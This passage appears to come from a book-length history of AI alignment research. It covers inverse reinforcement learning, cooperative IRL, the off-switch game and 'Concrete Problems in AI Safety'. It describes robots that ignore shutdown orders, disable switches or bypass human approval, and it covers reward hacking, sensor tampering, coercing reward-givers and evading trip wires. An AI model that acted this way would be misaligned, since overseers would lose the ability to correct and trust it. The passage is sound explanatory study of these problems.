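The third row is a problem for another reason. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her whole policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the policy. "She just does this" is little more than the policy, so it is among the shortest explanations. So is the theory that she always wanted to do exactly what she did, which implies that nobody ever makes a mistake.

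The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, one in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. Somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is short, but they would need to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that sensible accounts of a person are longer than these degenerate ones, citing evidence that people disagree across cultures about what counts as rational. The problem with the minus signs does not depend on this conjecture.

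Another result shows how badly a machine could do if it doesn't know the reward function. For any policy it follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how often a machine would do that badly.

### Replies and recent work

People work out what their friends want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about one another that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. They called these normative assumptions and hoped that a small set of them, with enough data, would determine the rest. For instance, a designer might assume that people choose better when calm than when tempted. This approach is reasonable, but it loses some of IRL's appeal because somebody has to choose the assumptions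 and could choose them badly.

In simple cases, an observer can learn a lot about a person's preferences from modest assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that uncertainty can make preferences easier to identify from yes-or-no decisions, even when the person decides imperfectly. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever their chance of having a disease is above 20%. At that threshold, 0.2 times the harm of a missed case equals 0.8 times the harm of needless treatment, so the doctor considers a missed case four times as bad as needless treatment. If every patient had either a 1% or a 99% chance, doctors with very different priorities would treat the same people, and an observer would learn little. The inference assumes that the doctor is trying to avoid both kinds of mistake, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

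Poor choices can also be informative when the observer knows they are poor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) uses several demonstrators of differing skill to shrink the set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations, but someone must already know who the good demonstrators are.

Another difficulty is that most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour. Russell gave Quanta the example of a household robot that cooks the cat because the fridge is empty and the children are hungry. The family had probably never had a reason to show the robot how they felt about cooking the cat. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. His example is that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one.

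De Font-Reaulx suggests inferring values from other values. People want many things as means to something else, so a machine could use a person's more basic aims and beliefs about the world to predict how they would value other things, such as a scorpion. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic worth plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if it has no intrinsic worth. Ordinary IRL might infer from her visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and a robot relying on that inference would keep urging her to get vaccinated even if she turned out to be immune.

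This is a philosophical argument with a proposed formula, which de Font-Reaulx did not test on people or build into a system. It also needs its own normative assumption, that people reason competently from ends to means. He acknowledges that it leaves open what a machine should do when a person's beliefs are false. If a man smokes only because he thinks it has almost no effect on his health, the machine can infer that he wants a cigarette and that he would not want one if he knew more, but it must still decide whether to give him one.

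## What follows from defining value alignment as a game between a human and a robot?

In June 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formally defined value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the reward set by the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. A robot that plays this game well has reasons to watch the human, ask questions and accept correction, even if nobody programs it to. But those reasons depend on strong assumptions about the human and about the robot's starting beliefs, and later researchers found cases where they fail.

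All four authors, including Russell, worked at Berkeley. The definitions and numbers below come from the fourth arXiv version of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dated 17 February 2024. The version published in 2016 by NIPS, a machine learning conference, has the same experiments.

### Two complaints about watching and copying

One complaint about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), familiar from Russell's coffee example, was that the robot should not end up wanting its owner's coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was easy to fix. The robot's objective should always be to maximise reward for the human, and it should use what it learns about her to do that.

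The other complaint about standard IRL was harder to deal with. Standard IRL assumes that the human does her task efficiently, as if no robot were there. But someone making coffee efficiently won't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if she leaves the pot on the hot plate. Standard IRL doesn't allow for the human to stop and explain, as a good teacher would, or for the robot to act like a good pupil, who might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup and get it wrong.

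### The parts of the game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) has eight elements. In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies, and the robot does not know how much the person prefers paper clips to staples.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many of each item she owns, and the round |
| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Make two staples, one of each, or two paper clips |
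| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paper clips |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | New items join the pile |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, the hidden part of the reward function | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | θ per paper clip and 1 − θ per staple |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and θ | Every θ is equally likely |
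| γ | How much later rewards count | 1, so the rounds simply add up |

The human learns θ, the parameters of the reward function, before the first move. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot is scored on the human's actual reward, not on its estimate of that reward, so it gains nothing by settling on an estimate that is easy to satisfy. Because the players share a reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, without the designers having to add a bonus for either.

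In an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, an assistant also had to work out a hidden goal, but the human was part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player, which lets them ask how she should act if she knows that the robot is learning from her.

### Why a belief is enough

Finding the best pair of policies is easier in a CIRL game than in a general cooperative game with private information. In the general case, each player has to consider everything the other might have seen, and known algorithms can take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

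Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is below a third". The human applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator sees what she does and uses it to update the probability of each θ.

The coordinator therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Markov decision process whose single decision-maker can't see the whole state. The hidden part here is θ, so a game with 100 world states and ten possible values of θ becomes a POMDP with 1,000 states.

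The robot therefore only needs to track the state of the world and its own belief about θ. Suppose it believes there is a 70% chance that its owner prefers staples. Whether it reached that figure through one clear hint or fifty faint ones makes no difference to what either player should do next. The human must also track the robot's belief, because what is worth teaching depends on what the robot already believes.

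The single-agent problem is still large. With ten values of θ and three possible human actions, the coordinator chooses among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at every step. In the reviews NIPS published for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one of the four reviewers thought the proof of the reduction was either wrong or unclear, though later work on these games relies on the result.

### Paper clips and staples

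In the office example, the human makes her two items first. The robot then makes its items without learning anything more, so it does best by acting as if θ equals the average of the values it considers possible. If that average is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paper clips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot should make 50 of each when m is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of whichever item seems more valuable.

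An expert who ignores the robot makes two of the item she prefers, or one of each if θ is exactly ½. When a robot using IRL sees her make two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and ½, takes the average, ¼, and makes 90 staples. If θ is really 0.49, she only slightly prefers staples, and the robot's estimate is far too low.

| Her choice at θ = 0.49 | Her items are worth | The robot makes | Its items are worth | Total |
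|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 in the first round, she gains 4.1 in the second.

The same comparison shows when she should do this. Making two staples leads to a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. One of each is at least as good as two staples when

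92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, so θ ≥ 41/92

By the same reasoning, making one of each is at least as good as making two paper clips when 92θ ≤ 51, that is, when θ ≤ 51/92. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

A robot that expects the human to act this way has no reason to change its responses. If the human makes two staples, the robot now estimates an average θ of about 0.22 and still makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, it estimates ½ and still makes 50 of each. Since neither player can do better by changing alone, the two policies form an equilibrium. The expert's policy is not part of an equilibrium in this game, because she would do better by abandoning it.

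Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim only that games like this exist, and the example proves that they do. But the benefit here is small. The total, averaged over all values of θ, rises from 69 to about 69.27, because her choice changes for only 11% of those values.

### Demonstrations on a grid

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also compares the two kinds of demonstration in a simulation. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the run. The robot then starts from a random square and chooses its own moves. A square's value depends on its distance from either 3 or 10 fixed points, and the robot has to infer how much each point matters.

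In the expert demonstration, the human goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that square is. In the instructive demonstration, the human gives up some reward to show the robot more of the map. In the paper's illustration, this means visiting both high-reward areas.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen reward functions with 3 points and 500 with 10. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by maximising its inferred reward function instead of the true one. Instructive demonstrations led to clearly lower regret with either number of points, and the inferred rewards matched the true ones more closely on two other measures.

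The robot did best when it expected the human to be fairly efficient but not perfect. If it expected the human to move at random, it learned nothing from her moves. If it expected her to move perfectly, many different reward functions predicted the same path, so she had no way to show the robot which one was correct.

No people took part in the experiment. The program that produced the instructive paths took into account how the robot would interpret them, which real users might not know. One reviewer wanted an experiment with real data. Another asked whether the result arose because the robot saw only one demonstration. Several expert paths might have revealed more of the map.

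The paper ends by returning to Wiener's warning about purposes. It favors machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along" over machines that are given a specific purpose, but it does not prove that a CIRL robot would converge in this way.

### The Berkeley centre

The Center for Human-Compatible AI was founded that summer under Russell's leadership. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, and the center's *UC Berkeley* (2016) announced the grant on 29 August. The listed co-investigators and collaborators included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the paper; Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel; and the psychologist Tom Griffiths.

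Open Philanthropy wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field, and knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than Russell. It estimated a 50% chance that, within two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

Value alignment came first among the centre's planned topics, with inverse reinforcement learning from text and video as an example. The centre might also study trade-offs among people, the stability of values over time, and how to define a reward in terms such as "health" and "death" that a machine can only partly observe. The 2016 game leaves out most of this because it has one human whose reward function never changes.

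### A reason to leave the switch alone

In November 2016 the same four researchers applied the idea to Omohundro's argument that a machine with almost any objective will resist being switched off. MIRI had tried to make a machine indifferent to its off button. In slides on MIRI's website, Hadfield-Menell went further and asked for an agent that wants to let the human turn it off but otherwise wants to stay on.

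In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the robot three options. It can carry out an action immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and having the robot off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot does not.

If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Without her, the robot can get only the average of U, or zero if that average is negative. It gains

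E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

by waiting, where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. This can never be negative. If U is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, the robot expects nothing from acting at once and ¼ from waiting, because U is positive half the time and then averages ½.

| The robot thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere from | Acting at once | Waiting | Gain from waiting |
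|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 to 3 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| −1 to 9 | 4 | 4.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The robot gains from waiting as long as it thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good, because it learns something about U from her decision. If lightning switched it off instead, the robot would learn nothing about U, and waiting would be no better than the best of its other options.

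The incentive to wait can also be fragile. In the third row of the table, a delay that reduced the payoff by 0.1 would be enough to make the robot act without asking. A robot that learns well should become more confident over time, and so have less to gain by waiting.

Humans can also make mistakes about when to switch a robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8. If the robot instead waits for the human to decide, and she chooses wrongly with probability ε, the expected value is 0.9(1 − ε) − 0.1ε = 0.9 − ε. The robot therefore waits only if it thinks she is wrong less than 10% of the time, which is its own chance of being wrong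 if it acts at once.

They derive a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices depend closely on what the action is worth. The second term is the value that would be lost if her interventions were random.

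A designer could make the robot more deferential by increasing σ, its uncertainty about the action's value U. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that any more uncertainty makes it less useful to the human, especially if it has many actions to choose from. They also pointed out that the switch is the robot's only source of information about U in this game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn U and then decide for itself.

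### A robot uncertain about the wrong thing

Both papers assume that the robot has the right list of possible reward functions and sensible probabilities for them. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined what a programming error would do. MIRI supported his research.

In his example, a risky action has a reward of 2 − 52θ and a safe one has a reward of 1. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the reward for the risky action is equally likely to be 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. A robot with this error calculates the reward as 2 + 52θ and prefers the risky action whatever θ is. It is still uncertain about θ, but nothing it could learn would change its choice, so it ignores an order to shut down.

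In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1. These cases reduce the average result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 points, the human should expect to lose overall, whatever orders she gives.

Forcing the robot to obey the shutdown order helps. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. But the faulty version will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can, and the expected loss then returns.

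One could reply that the designers should have made the robot unsure about the sign as well. Carey objected that reasoning about every possible reward function is intractable, so real designers will have to take shortcuts, any of which could contain the fatal mistake. He also considered a test proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot starts by obeying every order and keeps obeying if it can't predict the orders. A robot that mistakes a good action for a bad one could pass this test, because it would see the human repeatedly choosing what it takes to be the same action.

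Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong. He thought a CIRL framework could describe such a system, so he was arguing only against relying on uncertainty alone. His argument seems right, because an off switch is most useful when something else has already gone wrong.

### When the robot knows more

In the off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the robot's action is worth, but real people often know less than the machine about what it is doing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases, even a perfect assistant should sometimes act without asking a perfectly rational human.

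In their example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the expected value is 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, because being asked now tells her the code is modern.

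The assistant bypasses her here for her own benefit. Worryingly, designers can't tell from behaviour alone whether an assistant that avoids oversight is helping. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could leave every decision to her and the result would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues also prove that partial remedies can backfire, because giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the best assistant defer less often.

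### Agreeing on a code

The best pair of policies in a CIRL game is the best the players could do if they agreed on everything in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program the human to follow her policy, and left coordination to future work.

In the office example, the players could agree that two paper clips mean "I want staples". This odd code would lose at most two points compared with the obvious one, and once both players used it, neither would gain by changing alone. But if the human used the obvious code and the robot expected the odd one, she could ask for staples and get 90 paper clips, so people and robots need to share conventions as well as a reward function.

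A robot can also fail by not expecting a message at all. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, a person who wants an L can put the next block on top or at the side, and a person who wants the other shape has to put it at the side. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in the other shape, and she puts the block at the side. A plain IRL robot reasons that somebody building an L would do this half the time, so it raises its belief only to

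0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

and completes the L. If she puts the block on top, it completes the L as well. She has no move that would get her the shape she wants, although the robot is updating its beliefs correctly for a person who ignores it.

A robot that expects her to teach would reason that someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top to make this clear, so a block on the side must mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning settles the question in one step for a special class of games. Other researchers worry that such a robot would misread people who are not trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to people's actions, which gives people more control over the outcome.

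### One person who knows what she wants

In the game, θ belongs to one person, stays the same and is known to her from the start. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for human values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned groups of people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension, although the off-switch paper suggested that its single human could, at the extreme, stand for the whole human race.

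In an interview for *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell said, "We don't have to know what we want," because what people ask for is only evidence of what they want. In his version of the story, a robot would have questioned Midas's wish and suggested a magic word for turning chosen objects to gold. The formal game, by contrast, assumes that the human observes θ, the parameters of her reward function, even though she may be unable to write the function down. The best policies have her act on θ. A robot in this game could correct a badly worded wish, but it would need a different model to help a person who has not made up her mind.

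Researchers have since relaxed the assumption that preferences stay the same in assistance games, as CIRL and its relatives are now usually called. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which θ can change every round. But they require the sequence of changes to be fixed before play begins, and they prove that learning has fundamental limits if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. That case matters because an assistant that people use every day may change what they want.

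### From twenty goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

Larger games are hard to solve even when the assumptions hold. With ten values of θ and three actions for each player, the one-round game studied by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues has 3¹⁰ × 3³ = 1,594,323 possible pairs of policies. In July 2026 they gave the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for the repeated game. Over time, the players' average score reaches at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have scored. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

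The algorithms deal with coordination by having the human change her strategy only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. Halving the shortfall from the guaranteed share takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code in advance. The guarantee requires the human to follow a particular algorithm and the assistant to see the true reward after every round, neither of which is realistic for an assistant helping an ordinary person.

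Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), another Berkeley group, accepted weaker guarantees to study a much larger game. In *AssistanceZero*, they trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. The assistant can't see the house plan. Each correct change to a block scores one point and each wrong change loses one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

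A standard reinforcement learning method failed, apparently because the assistant learned early that placing blocks usually loses points and so did almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the plan and the human's next action, and uses these predictions to search ahead as a chess program does. With a simulated human, it built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

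Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a version of the standard method that rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which made it slightly more useful. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself and earn the reward. That risk is a practical reason for the human and robot to share a reward, as they do in the original game.

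They then tested AssistanceZero with real people. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were also impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others like them.

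The experiment makes the approach look much more practical than it did in 2016, but it still relies on several of the older assumptions. Each participant worked from a transparent blueprint of the house, so they knew exactly what they wanted and it never changed. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained the assistant against a fixed model of human behaviour. The assistant learned to respond to people, but they did not use the training to find out how people should teach it. The original paper had made that part of the problem by treating the human as a player.

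They left language models for future work. In their proposal, the messages in a conversation would be the actions, and a description of the user's task would replace θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This might encourage assistants to ask more questions, but only if someone designs the judge so that its scores match what real users want.

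## How did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describe the problem without speaking of values?

In June 2016, the month the Berkeley group defined value alignment as a game, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described many of the same failures as accidents in machine learning. They set out five research problems, illustrated each with an office-cleaning robot and never used the phrase "human values". They usually judged a system by what its designer had meant it to do. That standard covers most of the robot's mishaps, but for side effects they also had to appeal to people's preferences and interests.

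### What the authors had written before

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They knew the arguments about values well. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano's work, and in the acknowledgements the six thanked Hadfield-Menell of the Berkeley group and Jessica Taylor of MIRI for helpful discussions.

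At least two of the six had doubts about MIRI. In October 2013, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky said at a meeting with Yudkowsky that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI had a bad strategy (transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013).

In an interview with Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, Amodei explained how he came to the subject. He had worked on speech recognition, where a system trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers does very well until the speech is accented or there is background noise. He became more worried as researchers began to use reinforcement learning to control physical equipment. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but wanted researchers to stick, for now, to systems that existed or probably would within a few years. He also wanted to review the relevant machine learning research in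 one place, because it was scattered among groups that rarely referred to one another.

Amodei and colleagues credit earlier informal writing by Steinhardt and Christiano as an inspiration. Both men had written about values quite openly.

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt (2015) argued that AI deserves as much care as a bridge, partly because machine learning systems are so brittle. One program for recognising names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset but 58% accurate on another that looked similar. He also tentatively concluded that AI deserves more care than a bridge. One of his five global risks was a very capable system that pursues a narrow goal and harms "humans or human value" along the way.

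Steinhardt also argued that values are harder to learn than facts, because events can expose a machine's false beliefs but may never show that its values are wrong. He therefore put value learning first in his list of research topics, but warned that people often act immorally and change their values over time, so their behaviour is poor evidence of their ideals. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included brittleness among its five problems in 2016, but not value learning.

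In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, Christiano called his posts speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems. In the post reproduced as Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, he described AI control as getting AI systems to do what we want, to the best of their abilities. More precisely, he wanted AI systems to be as nearly as possible as good at serving "our values" as they are at pursuing any others.

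He wanted scalable methods, meaning ones that would keep working as AI improved. Suppose a user trains an assistant by pressing a reward button whenever it does well. This works while the user can judge the results. But if the assistant becomes a world-class party planner, the user can no longer tell which plans are good and will reward the ones that look good. The assistant might also get more reward by deceiving or threatening the user.

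Another of his posts, reproduced as Arbital's *The steering problem*, describes an AI that organises an academic conference and tries to maximise people's satisfaction with it. Measuring satisfaction thoroughly would make the conference much more expensive, but if it were measured superficially, the AI would design the conference to do well on those superficial measures. The same dilemma appears in the 2016 paper as the problem of overseeing a robot efficiently.

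### What counts as an accident

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from the poor design of a real-world AI system. Typically, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful results that nobody expected. Programming a robot to steal would instead be misuse, which the paper lists separately, along with privacy, fairness, security and economic policy.

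"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not start from superintelligence. Much of the public discussion had been about extreme scenarios, which the paper called unnecessary and said could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It cited two critics of Bostrom's book on this point, one of them Ernest Davis. It described larger accidents as hard to gauge but worth preparing for, and argued that all five problems would matter more as systems became more autonomous and worked in more complicated surroundings.

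Amodei and colleagues sort the problems by where the design goes wrong. The objective may be wrong, so that even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. The objective may be right but impractical to check often. Or it may be right, but the system does damage because it has not learned enough about the world.

| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
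| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Shuts its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| Objective too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throws out a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Bad behaviour from incomplete learning | Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Bad behaviour from incomplete learning | Distributional shift | Uses harsh factory cleaners in an office |

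### When the objective is right

The designer of a cleaning robot might really care how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. If each inspection takes two hours and the robot needs 1,000 practice sessions, somebody has to spend 2,000 hours inspecting. The designer will be tempted to reward something quicker to check, such as the absence of visible dirt.

Amodei and colleagues suggested letting the robot see its true score only occasionally, although every session still counts. Inspecting 1% of the sessions cuts the work to 20 hours. The robot then has to learn which easily observed signs predict the true score, and when they stop predicting it. Hiding a mess under the rug may please the user at a glance, but it breaks the link between the user's reaction and the true score. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid it, provided the inspectors look under the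 rug. Amodei and colleagues note in a footnote that the proposal draws heavily on one of Christiano's essays.

Exploration is a problem because a learning system has to try actions whose results it does not know. A common method is to act at random occasionally. Suppose a cleaning robot does this on 1% of its steps, and one of its 100 possible actions is to put the wet mop in a socket. It then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so at each step, and about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 steps. Designers often program a system to avoid the few disasters they can foresee, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Foreseeing the disasters is harder when the system runs a power grid. Alternatives include practising in simulation, learning from demonstrations and exploring only where a trusted program could still recover. Amodei and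 colleagues thought that a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous, just as a person needs to know very little about tigers to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

Distributional shift occurs when a system is used in situations that differ from those it was trained on. Suppose 90% of the floors in a robot's training data are factory floors and 10% are office floors, and the robot picks the wrong cleaner for 1% of factory floors and 20% of office floors. Its error rate in training is 2.9%. In a building where the proportions are reversed, its error rate is 18.1%.

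Designers can sometimes predict this by reweighting the old data, counting each office floor nine times and each factory floor one-ninth of a time. But this method assumes that floors that look the same need the same treatment in both places, which designers cannot check without new labels. Reweighting also doesn't help with things missing from the old data, such as an office pet, which the robot might try to wash with soap. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a system to recognise when its training had not prepared it for a situation, and to ask for help or act conservatively.

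### Gaming the reward

The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again is an example of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues anticipated the objection that such mistakes only show that individual designers are incompetent. They answered that the mistakes have general causes, which researchers can study, and named six of them.

One cause is imperfect observation, which also explains why a robot might cover its camera with a photograph of a clean floor. If a cleaning robot earns points for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. In principle, there is always a reward function based on actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. For the cleaning robot, that function would have to estimate whether the office was clean from everything the robot had seen and done, so the robot would gain nothing by closing its eyes after seeing a spill. In practice, such functions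 are often too complicated to use.

Goodhart's law is another cause. A designer might notice that cleaners who use more bleach clean more of the office, and reward the robot for the bleach it uses. Suppose cleaning with a litre of bleach takes ten minutes, while pouring it down the drain takes one. In the same amount of time, a robot that pours bleach away earns ten times the reward of one that cleans properly, but cleans nothing. Bleach use was a good measure only because human cleaners had no reason to waste bleach, and the reward gives the robot a reason to.

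Some measures reinforce themselves. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, the larger type attracts more clicks, which makes the advertisements look even more popular.

Rewards that refer to abstract concepts are vulnerable in a different way, because a program may have to learn the concept from examples and could then badly overrate some unusual case. A reader of Steinhardt's essay had already made a similar point about learned utility functions. Learning algorithms are normally judged by their average error, but a powerful maximiser could seek out a single large error, however far from the training examples. This is a good reason to doubt that a learned reward is safe to maximise just because it was accurate in testing.

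The hardest cause to remove may be that a reward is always computed somewhere physical, such as in a sensor or a set of transistors. A program that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts its score. If a person supplies the reward, the program could gain by coercing or harming that person. Such tampering is often called wireheading. The remaining cause is complexity, since a more complicated system is more likely to contain a bug that a person or the system itself can exploit.

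Amodei and colleagues suggested ten partial remedies, several with obvious gaps. Capping the reward prevents extreme payoffs, but a robot that shuts its eyes can still earn the ordinary maximum. Combining several reward functions helps only if the same trick doesn't work on all of them. A designer could also plant a vulnerability as a trip wire and stop the system if it exploits it, but a capable system might recognise the trip wire and misbehave elsewhere.

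A more promising idea is to score a plan before the robot carries it out, while the old reward function can still penalise a plan to replace it. Once the robot has made the replacement, the new function will score that change highly. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug but does not want to become an addict.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed training a system so that it cannot learn how its reward is generated. In MIRI's agenda of the following month, Taylor et al. rejected this kind of solution for the long term because it depends on the system's ignorance of a fact it could discover. Their objection seems right for very capable machines, but blinding the system was still a reasonable experiment for researchers who wanted something to test in 2016.

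### Penalising side effects

The vase is an example of Russell's missing-variable problem. A reward for moving a box across the room doesn't account for vases, so the robot will break one for the slightest gain in speed. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls. Amodei and colleagues asked whether a single general penalty could cover all of these. Avoiding broken furniture is useful in many jobs, so a solution developed for one robot might work for another.

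The simplest version penalises distance from the starting state. If s₀ is the state at the start and sᵢ the state now, the robot tries to maximise

task reward − λ d(sᵢ, s₀)

where d measures how different the two states are and λ sets the size of the penalty. Say that moving the box earns 10 points, going round the vase costs 1 point, and d counts the objects that have changed. With no penalty, the robot scores 10 if it breaks the vase and 9 if it goes round, so it breaks the vase. With λ = 2, it scores 10 − 4 = 6 if it breaks the vase, since the vase and the box have both changed, and 9 − 2 = 7 if it goes round. If λ is below 1, it still breaks the vase. If λ is above 9, it leaves the box where it is.

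This works in an empty room. But suppose three people are about to put on their coats and go home, and the robot can stop them but loses 1 point for each person it stops. A missing coat is a change from the starting state, so the robot gains by keeping the coats where they are. A robot penalised this way will resist any change, including natural events and other people's actions.

Amodei and colleagues also considered comparing the future if the robot follows its plan with the future if it does nothing. The coats would be gone from the building even if the robot did nothing, so their absence no longer counts against the robot.

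| The robot's plan | Score when compared with the starting state | Score when compared with standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round the vase, lets people leave | 9 − 8 = 1 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Breaks the vase, lets people leave | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
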